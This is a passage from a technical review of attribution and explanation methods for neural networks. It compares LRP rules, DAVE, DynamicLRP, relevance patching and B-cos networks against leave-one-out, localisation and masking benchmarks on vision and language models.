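On DeiT image classifiers, PA-LRP increased the overlap between the relevance map and the object's outline from 50.1% to 51.4% for the base model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. Masking the least relevant patches first degraded predictions less with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP. When the most relevant patches were masked first, PA-LRP was better in only half of the comparisons.

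### Averaging the effective linear map

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, return to the value path and add a form of smoothing. They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to the input, plus a bias. The derivative then has two parts:

$$F(x)=W(x)\,x+b,\qquad \frac{dF}{dx}=W(x)+\frac{dW}{dx}\,x$$

The matrix $W(x)$ is the effective linear map. For attention it contains the attention weights, for layer normalization the reciprocal of the standard deviation, and for GELU the gate. DAVE discards the part of the derivative that describes how $W(x)$ changes with the input.

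DAVE computes this with a conditioned forward pass. Each layer gets two copies of its input, one of them detached. The layer calculates $W$ from the detached copy and applies it to the other. The forward values stay the same, and the gradient contains only $W$. Up to this point, DAVE holds the same quantities constant as LibraGrad does for an ordinary vision transformer.

The argument for discarding $dW/dx$ is that it can be large even where $W$ barely changes. For example, the weight $w(x)=1+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 1% of 1, but near $x=1$ the derivative of $w(x)\,x$ swings between about −9 and 11. This is a good reason to distrust the derivative as a measure of influence, but it doesn't show that the influence is small. In the attention example, removing the query changes the first weight from 0.75 to 0.5.

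Even the effective linear map produces grid-like patterns in vision transformers, because the network cuts the image into patches. DAVE therefore averages the map over 50 altered copies of the image. Each copy is rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to a tenth of its width and height, mixed with noise, and sometimes mirrored. DAVE maps each result back to the original orientation before averaging, then multiplies the average by the original pixels. Averaging blurs patterns tied to the patch grid but keeps those that move with the object. The averaged map generally no longer reproduces the output for the original image, so conservation is lost again.

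Wróbel and colleagues measured localisation on ImageNet with the grid pointing game, using 500 two-by-two grids, and with the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box. Each cell shows the grid score, then the box score, in percent. Chefer-LRP is an older method that combines attention weights with gradients and gives one score per patch.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO ViT-B |
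|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7 / 55.3 | 30.3 / 62.7 | 30.0 / 67.3 | 33.3 / 70.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 / 60.8 | 54.6 / 68.2 | 53.8 / 77.7 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 / 80.8 | 55.5 / 79.6 | 52.3 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 / 78.6 | 63.5 / 82.2 | 65.8 / 82.4 | 51.3 / 83.4 |

DAVE had the best grid score on every model and the best box score on three of the four. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages ordinary gradients over noisy images, barely improved on gradient × input, so averaging alone isn't enough. But Wróbel and colleagues give no scores for the effective linear map without averaging, so it is unclear how much each step contributes.

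The faithfulness test removed pixels starting with the least relevant, and the class probability stayed most stable with DAVE. This shows that DAVE identifies unimportant pixels well. The result is weaker evidence of how well it ranks the important ones, because those are removed last.

### Rules for elementary operations

With all these methods, someone has to find the relevant layers in each new architecture and attach rules to them. Lee and Millan Arias try to avoid this with DynamicLRP. It applies a relevance rule to each elementary operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in the graph that deep-learning libraries record to compute gradients.

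The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients require. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't keep their values, but an LRP rule needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder called a promise:

1. It postpones the addition and continues down the graph until it reaches operations that stored their values.
2. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values.
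3. It divides the relevance and passes it down the branches it has already explored.

Skip connections can deadlock this process, because one branch may need a value that is unavailable until another branch finishes. In that case, the algorithm continues the search before propagating any relevance.

DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. The models included language, image and speech transformers, as well as Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. On VGG-16, it scored 1.77 in the blurring test, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library.

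Lee and Millan Arias also explained the answers of two language models on SQuAD. The most relevant token was in the predicted answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This test is probably easy, because such models typically score each token as a possible start or end of the answer, and skip connections link that score directly to the same token.

Even when an operation has a rule, the rule can be a poor one. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. If the terms are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, the terms receive 3 and 1, so the term that lowered the sum counts as support. Bach and colleagues used the same kind of division in their example of a senseless scheme. Transformers perform an addition at every skip connection, so this choice could affect the whole relevance map.

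Working with elementary operations also makes the explanation depend more on how a programmer wrote the network. For example, DynamicLRP has a rule for layer normalization as a single operation, but if the code implements the mean, the subtraction and the division as separate operations, DynamicLRP applies a separate rule to each. The two versions compute the same function but could receive different maps.

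## Do the rules predict what happens when parts of a language model's input or computation are removed?

The LRP rules for transformers differ mainly in how they treat attention. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through them to the queries and keys. One way to test these rules is to delete a word from the input or replace an activation inside the model, then check whether the relevance predicted the change in the output.

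### Deleting one token at a time

Leave-one-out measures a token's effect directly. For an input $x$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that token. Each token requires an extra forward pass, so a review of 500 tokens takes 501 passes. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is.

The scores depend only on the function the network computes, so networks with the same outputs always get the same scores. But they need not add up to the output. In the product of three factors, removing any factor makes the product 0, so each factor scores the full output of 24, for a total of 72. The scores can also total less than the output when one input can substitute for another. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(3,3)$, removing either input changes nothing, so both scores are 0, yet removing both lowers the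 output by 3. The same may happen in a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful". A map that conserves relevance must add up to the output, so it cannot reproduce either set of scores.

Deleting a token can also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, the same problem that affects images with missing pixels.

### How closely LRP agrees with leave-one-out

You et al. measured the agreement on two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews from SST and IMDB. They hid one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, the score before the model converts it to a probability. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation between these changes and the tokens' relevance, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

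They also computed a removal score, which is the gap between two output curves, one from deleting the least relevant tokens first and the other from deleting the most relevant tokens first. A higher score is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
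| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.)

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. Even the best correlation, 0.52, is moderate.

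The first row shows that the two measures test different things. Leave-one-out predicts single deletions perfectly by definition, but both versions of LRP got higher removal scores. On IMDB, part of the gap may arise because the removal test deleted blocks of 16 tokens while leave-one-out scored tokens one by one. On SST, both tests used single tokens, so interactions between tokens are the more likely cause. A good removal score is therefore weak evidence that a map predicts the effect of deleting one particular word.

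You et al. rescaled every map to sum to one, which may have affected the correlations. Rescaling normally doesn't change a correlation, but dividing by a negative total reverses the sign of every value in the map, which could hurt methods whose totals are often negative.

To find out where the attention rule matters, they started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in only some of the layers. On SST, changing only layer 10 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, while changing any one of the first three layers raised it by at most 0.01. Changing the last six layers raised it to 0.55, slightly better than changing all twelve. On IMDB, changing the first seven to nine layers gave the best result, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. Changing the middle layers helped on both datasets, but changing the last layers helped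 on SST and hurt on IMDB, so the experiment doesn't show which layers should use which rule in general.

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule, which relies on a first-order approximation that can fail for a change as large as a deletion. However, holding the attention weights constant both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The halving accumulates across layers and could by itself lower the correlation with leave-one-out. A variant that halves the relevance and then discards the half meant for the softmax would separate the two causes.

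Results from their small networks for handwritten digits also suggest that the softmax isn't the only problem. These networks have no softmax, yet the correlation between AttnLRP's relevance scores and the effects of removing single pixels was 0.07 for one way of grouping the multiplications and −0.07 for the other.

### Sentences in which one word determines the verb

In their 2025 comparison of methods for transformer language models, Arras and colleagues used sentences in which grammar determines which word is the evidence for the verb's form, rather than deletion. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. The benchmark contains about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences for each model, all with at least one distractor like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the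 correct and incorrect verb forms.

Arras and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, using only the sentences where the model preferred the correct form (92% to 97% of the sentences). One of the methods, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit into contributions from each attention and feed-forward block. It traces the attention contributions down to the input tokens, holding attention weights constant, but doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions any further. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, because that would have required a substantial redesign.

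The table gives the percentage of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
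| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Changing the backward rules gave much better results than gradient × input, which did no better than chance on GPT-2 small. But the best attention rule depended on the model. AttnLRP did better than constant weights on BERT and Llama, and slightly worse on GPT-2. The share of positive relevance on the subject followed the same pattern. On the smaller Llama model, this share was 39% with AttnLRP and 22% with constant weights. On GPT-2 small, it was 32% with AttnLRP and 37% with constant weights.

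Arras and colleagues can't explain why the model families differ. Rotary position encodings might favour AttnLRP on Llama, since they act only through the attention scores, but AttnLRP also did better on BERT, which doesn't use them.

The results also depended on the metric. One metric counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had positive relevance, or was outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. Gradient × input scored highest on this metric, at roughly 50% to 60%, but random maps score about the same, and all the LRP variants scored below random. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption is wrong, because a good map can give words outside the subject some positive relevance.

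Errors in the annotations can affect the score even more than the choice of rule. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those annotations and 0.81 with the corrected ones. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the subject's most relevant token. The corrected annotations come from an automatic parser, so they also contain some mistakes.

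This localisation test assumes that the models rely on the subject. The distractors make that plausible, but other words can also reveal the number, such as "these" before a plural noun. On BERT-base, the rule that treats attention weights as constant agreed better with leave-one-out on film reviews in one study, but AttnLRP was better at finding the subject in the other. The studies also differed in task and fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the measure or the task caused the reversal.

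### Replacing activations inside the model

Researchers who want to know which parts of a model produce a behaviour intervene on its activations instead of its input. Activation patching takes two prompts, an original $x$ and a patch prompt $x'$ that differs in one respect. It runs the model on $x$, but overwrites the activation of one component $n$ with the value it has on $x'$. With $L$ for the output measure of interest, the component's effect is

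$$c(n)=\mathbb E\big[L(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x'))-L(x)\big],$$

averaged over pairs of prompts.

Unlike deletion, activation patching inserts an activation that comes from a real sentence. The combination may still be unnatural, because the rest of the model continues to process the original prompt. The result also depends on the chosen pair of prompts, since a component that responds the same way to both gets a score of zero even if the model's output depends heavily on it. If two components carry the same information, replacing either one may have little effect. Activation patching also takes a lot of compute on large models, because every component needs its own forward pass.

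Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{AtP}}(n)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}\Big]$$

The estimate takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation goes from its original value to the new one.

### Relevance patching

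Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this procedure but replace the gradient with $\rho_n$, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. They call the result relevance patching (RelP):

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\rho_n(x)\Big]$$

Ordinary relevance multiplies $\rho$ by the activation, which amounts to comparing the activation with zero, whereas RelP compares it with its value on the patch prompt. RelP requires as much computation as attribution patching.

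RelP changes only the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to patching in the other direction, estimating the effect of inserting activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt. It therefore evaluates the coefficients on the corrupted prompt.

A small normalization layer shows when RelP should help. RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalization, divides a vector by its root mean square. For a vector $(a,b)$, the first output is

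$$y=\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}}.$$

At $(3,1)$, $y$ is 1.34. The gradient with respect to $a$ is only 0.045, because raising $a$ also raises the denominator. RelP treats the denominator as a constant, which gives a coefficient of 0.447. The following table compares the two estimates for two patches.

| Patch | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ from 3 to −3 | −2.68 | −0.27 | −2.68 |
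| $a$ from 3 to 6 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.34 |

RelP is exact when the patch changes only the vector's direction, and far off when the patch mostly changes its length. Prompts that differ only in which name fills each position probably produce vectors of similar length, which would favour RelP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested prompts of this kind. A typical one is "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and $L$ is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. For 100 pairs of prompts, they computed the correlation of each estimate with activation patching, separately for the residual stream (the running vector that the skip connections carry from layer to layer), the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching,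 then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
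| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP was closer to activation patching than attribution patching was in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were much weaker. With only one model of that size, it is hard to tell whether RelP gets worse with scale or works poorly on this model in particular.

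These experiments used no special rule for attention, so they don't help to choose between constant attention weights and AttnLRP. They held the normalization denominator and the gates of the activation functions constant and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, halved the gradient in gated products, so the improvement has to come from these changes. This fits the experiments of Ali and colleagues, in which the rule for layer normalization also contributed most of the gain.

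A high correlation shows that RelP ranks and weights the components roughly correctly, but not that it gets the absolute size of their effects right. A few components with very large effects can also dominate the correlation, and all 100 pairs come from three sentence templates.

A further experiment tested many components together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit, a small set of components, that makes Pythia-70M choose the right verb form. They selected the components with the highest scores on 300 sentences, replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, and measured how much of the behaviour remained on 100 new sentences:

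$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(\text{circuit})-L(\text{nothing})}{L(\text{full model})-L(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means the model with every component set to its average value. RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which needed ten gradient steps. About 100 sparse features, which a separate network extracts from the activations, accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 individual neurons to explain half. This test doesn't assume that the components' effects add together, and it uses sentences that weren't used to select the components.

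### Choosing and judging rules by the same test

No attention rule works best in every case, so researchers may test several on their own model and keep the best. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* for Cell2Sentence and scGPT, which are transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Cell2Sentence builds on language models such as Pythia and Gemma2, and represents a cell as a list of gene names, from most to least active. scGPT combines each gene's name with its measured activity. A linear classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type, and they used LRP to explain its score.

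They compared explanation methods with the same kind of removal score, but masked genes instead of tokens.

| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
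| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

They used this score to choose LRP over the other methods, and then to choose the combination of rules for each architecture. They chose AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT, and treated attention weights as constant for Gemma2.

The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well the winning combination would do on new data. LRP with either attention rule beat every other method on all three models, mostly by too much for this to matter. The lead was small on Pythia, where LRP with constant weights scored 1.20 and Integrated Gradients 1.16. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a search over LRP rules but no similar search over reference inputs for Integrated Gradients, so the extra tuning could explain part of that lead. The two attention rules' scores differ by only 4% to 15%, and the paper gives no error bars for them, so the choice of attention rule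 is much less certain than the choice of LRP.

The layer experiments by You and colleagues on film reviews give an idea of how much tuning can inflate the removal score. On SST, the score was 0.79 when they held the attention weights constant in all twelve layers. It rose to 0.98 when they did so in every layer except the first, the highest score of any combination they tried. Someone tuning on SST would have picked that combination and reported an improvement of almost a quarter. On IMDB, the same choice raised the score only from 6.75 to 6.76, and the correlation with leave-one-out didn't change on either dataset.

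Testing on new data would expose such a lucky choice, but would not correct a bias in the test itself. If masking favours a rule for the wrong reason, for example because masked inputs are unnatural, the rule will also score well on new cells masked in the same way. Detecting this bias requires a different kind of test, such as activation patching or a task with known evidence.

The single-cell study also tested a model that combines scGPT with a second network, called STATE, to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter perturbs one gene. As a precaution, the researchers ranked the genes by relevance in one set of cells and masked them in an independent set. Masking the most relevant genes first still changed the predictions more, with a difference of about 0.5 between the areas under the two curves.

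Testing the ranking on independent cells ensures that it reflects genes that matter across cells. A ranking computed and tested on the same cell could score well by finding inputs that happen to disrupt the model's output on that cell, much as Integrated Gradients did with the picture of the Swiss mountain dog. This precaution covers the choice of rules only if the researchers also made that choice without the test cells, and it doesn't make the masked inputs more natural.

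They also removed the input that identifies the perturbed gene. The correlation between predicted and observed changes fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depended on this input. The relevance assigned to it agreed well with the resulting changes in the output, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.814. This is stronger evidence than another gene-masking score would be, because it tests a different kind of input. The choice of attention rule made little difference in STATE. Replacing AttnLRP with constant weights gave rankings that correlated at 0.946 or higher with the originals, perhaps because STATE has only two transformer layers.

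The data for this model came from a simulation, so the researchers knew which genes regulate which. The relevance of the perturbed gene's activity identified its direct targets modestly but significantly better than chance. When the researchers masked that gene, however, the changes in the output identified the targets hardly better than chance. A relevance map that agrees with the known evidence may therefore still predict poorly what happens when that evidence is removed.

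## What is gained and lost when the forward computation itself is changed?

Researchers can also change the forward computation so that the output is easier to divide among the inputs. People can deploy B-cos networks and networks without biases, so the main drawback is any accuracy they lose. When researchers prune a network only to explain it, they lose no accuracy, but they have to show that the pruned network behaves like the original.

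### Networks without biases

One of the simplest changes is to train a network without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, wanted explanations that are fast enough to compute at every training step, so that training can penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. Integrated Gradients is slow because it typically needs 20 to 300 gradients per input. They proved that one gradient is enough if the network has no biases.

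A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by the same number:

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$$

Weighted sums, ReLU and max-pooling all have this property. A bias breaks it because the bias stays the same when the input grows. Two results follow from the equation:

1. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives $\nabla f(\alpha x)\cdot x=f(x)$. At $\alpha=1$ this becomes $\nabla f(x)\cdot x=f(x)$, so gradient × input adds up exactly to the output.
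2. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $\nabla f(\alpha x)=\nabla f(x)$. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to $x$.

Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero averages the gradient along this line. Since all the values are identical, the average is the gradient at $x$:

$$x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

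A bias can make Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give different attributions. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1)$ outputs 3 at $(3,2)$, where Gradient × input gives $(6,-2)$, which adds up to 4. The neuron outputs zero along the first quarter of the line from zero to this input, so Integrated Gradients gives three quarters of those values, $(4.5,-1.5)$, which adds up to 3. Without the bias, the output is 4 and both methods give $(6,-2)$.

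Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. The table gives the top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class was among the five highest-scoring) and the average relative difference between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Accuracy, with biases | Accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
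| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The ResNet-50 variant made about a fifth more errors without biases, although the losses in accuracy look small. The loss can also be much larger. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained standard ImageNet classifiers without biases as a comparison for their own networks. Their figures imply that top-1 accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on VGG-11, 2.6 on ResNet-50, 5.7 on DenseNet-161 and 7.3 on ResNet-101. Some of this loss may come from using a training procedure designed for networks with biases. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking the effect on a given model before adopting their method.

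Hesse and colleagues also tested the maps by blurring the least important parts of each image first and recording the score of the correct class, where higher is better. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient × input scored 7.38, the same as Integrated Gradients with 128 gradients. The gradient alone scored 3.87 and random maps 3.81. On the ordinary AlexNet, Integrated Gradients scored 7.57 and was also slightly ahead on the three other removal measures. Removing the biases therefore made the maps faster to compute but not better. They give no score for gradient × input on the ordinary AlexNet, so we can't tell how much the change improved that method.

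The speed matters during training. In one experiment, a small network used 118 medical attributes to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. It was trained on only 100 examples, with a penalty that favoured concentrating relevance on a few attributes. The bias-free version with gradient × input predicted better than other methods that use one gradient. Expected Gradients, which averages over randomly chosen reference inputs, needed about 32 references to match it. Hesse and colleagues estimate that using 32 references would make training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet take about 130 times as long.

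Homogeneity also makes a classifier insensitive to contrast. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor scales all class scores equally, so their ranking doesn't change. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply as contrast decreased, while that of the bias-free one did not change. However, the shortcut works only with a reference of zero, which may not be neutral for the task.

A map can have an exact total and still be unstable. The ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no biases, so Integrated Gradients loses its smoothing and its attribution jumps from one input to the other, just as it does with gradient × input.

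### How a B-cos layer works

B-cos networks change the weighted sum itself. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed them for image classification. An ordinary neuron without a bias computes

$$w^\top x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w),$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of the vector $x$ and the cosine measures how well the weights and the input align. A B-cos neuron rescales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and raises the cosine to the power $B$, keeping its sign. This is the same as multiplying the weighted sum by an extra factor:

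$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^\top x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B=1$ the neuron is linear. With larger $B$, it responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. At an angle of 60 degrees, the neuron reaches half of its maximum output with $B=1$ but only a quarter with $B=2$. Neurons with $B>1$ are non-linear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs.

For the explanation, one treats the factor as part of the weights. Each layer then multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $\widetilde W(a)$, whose rows are the unit-length weights scaled by their factors. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the effective linear map of the network:

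$$f(x)=\widetilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde W_2(a_2)\,\widetilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

The relevance of input $i$ for class $c$ is $W(x)_{ci}\,x_i$, and these values add up to the class score. With the familiar weights $(2,-1)$, the input $(3,2)$ and $B=2$, the calculation is:

1. The unit-length weights are $(0.89,-0.45)$, and the weighted sum is 1.79.
2. The input has length 3.61, so the cosine is $1.79/3.61=0.50$.
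3. The output is $1.79\cdot0.50=0.89$.
4. The effective weights are $0.50\cdot(0.89,-0.45)=(0.44,-0.22)$.
5. Multiplying by the input gives the relevances $(1.33,-0.44)$, which add up to 0.89.

Böhle and colleagues also encoded each pixel's colour as six values instead of three, adding $1-r$, $1-g$ and $1-b$ to $r$, $g$ and $b$. With only the first three, a black pixel would be all zeros and, like Brocki and Chung's black squares, could never receive relevance.

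### How training aligns the weights

A ReLU network without biases also has an exact effective linear map, namely its gradient, but that map is usually hard to interpret. B-cos networks are meant to learn weights that resemble the evidence. A B-cos neuron's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches this limit only if its weights point in the same direction as the input. Böhle and colleagues train the network with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a high score for the correct class. To produce high scores, the weights have to align with patterns typical of the class. A larger $B$ increases the pressure to align because it further lowers the output of poorly aligned neurons.

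In the paper's example, a classifier has to separate one cluster of points from others. With $B=1$, the best weights depended on where the other points were, but with a large $B$ they pointed at the cluster regardless.

The same network was trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of $B$. Each neuron consisted of two B-cos units and passed on the larger output, so the network was non-linear even with $B=1$. Accuracy was 93.5% with $B=1$, 93.8% with $B=1.25$, 93.2% with $B=2$ and 92.4% with $B=2.5$, while localisation improved considerably as $B$ increased. This is good evidence that alignment itself improves localisation, because the architecture and the way of computing the explanation stayed the same.

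On ImageNet, the B-cos versions of four standard networks ranged from 0.6 points more accurate than the originals to 1.9 points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours B-cos, because using two units per neuron doubled the number of weights. A B-cos DenseNet-121 of about the same size as the original reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the original. The extra calculations made training and prediction up to 60% slower, although Böhle and colleagues expect a better implementation to reduce the slowdown.

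### Accuracy and localisation in larger networks

In 2023, Böhle and colleagues added normalization layers without biases and extended the method to vision transformers. They measured localisation with the grid pointing game on 500 grids of photographs that the model had classified correctly and confidently. Each grid had nine photographs for the convolutional networks and four for the transformers, so spreading relevance evenly would score 11% and 25% respectively.

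The table's second column gives the change in accuracy relative to the ordinary version of the network. The last three columns give localisation scores for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network, and the B-cos network's effective linear map. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| B-cos network | Accuracy | Change | Int. Gradients, ordinary | Int. Gradients, B-cos | Effective linear map |
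|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 26.9 | 57.5 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 23.0 | 50.9 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5 | −1.4 | 27.6 | 45.2 | 86.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5 | −5.0 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0 | −10.3 | 39.8 | 57.6 | 69.8 |
| ViT-Base | 74.4 | −0.9 | 42.1 | 55.2 | 74.6 |
| ViT-Base with four convolutions first | 77.1 | +0.3 | 42.0 | 57.9 | 86.5 |

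Changing the forward computation barely reduces accuracy for ResNet-50 and the larger transformers, but the smallest transformer lost ten points. Böhle and colleagues point out that the longer training procedure had been carefully optimised for the ordinary ConvNeXt, which may explain some of the B-cos version's loss. Longer training made the B-cos ResNet-50 3.6 points more accurate but lowered its localisation score by 4 points, so a more accurate B-cos network isn't necessarily easier to explain.

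The table also lets readers separate the effect of the new model from that of the new explanation. On ResNet-50, changing the model while keeping Integrated Gradients raised the localisation score by 30.6 points. Replacing Integrated Gradients with the effective linear map on the same B-cos model added another 32.7 points, so about half of the total gain came from a choice about the backward pass. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the same choice accounted for 37.7 of the 46.5 points gained.

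Integrated Gradients is a fairly weak competitor on such grids. Böhle and colleagues also tested other methods, including Guided Backprop, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, on two of the networks, and the effective linear map outperformed them all. However, they didn't test LRP, which did best in Rao and colleagues' tests on ordinary networks when it used the z⁺ rule in the convolutions. These results therefore don't show that a B-cos network is easier to explain than an ordinary network with a good LRP composite.

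In the transformers, the effective linear map includes the attention weights as constants, as in the method by Ali and colleagues. Böhle and colleagues left the queries, keys and values as ordinary linear layers because this worked best. They also kept the position vectors that transformers add to the image patches. The map over the pixels leaves out their contribution, so the pixels' relevance does not add up exactly to the class score.

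### Biases the network learns on its own

If the normalization layers keep their biases, the output of a B-cos network becomes $W(x)\,x+b(x)$, and the map explains only the first term. Böhle and colleagues found that in small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, $b(x)$ accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores, so the map would have missed most of the reason the network preferred one class to the other.

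Removing the biases didn't always solve the problem, because some networks learned a substitute for them. One B-cos ResNet-18 used the top edge of the image, which every photograph has, to raise the scores of all classes. It then apparently used the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Its maps put most of the positive relevance on the image edge. They described the model correctly but would do badly on any localisation test.

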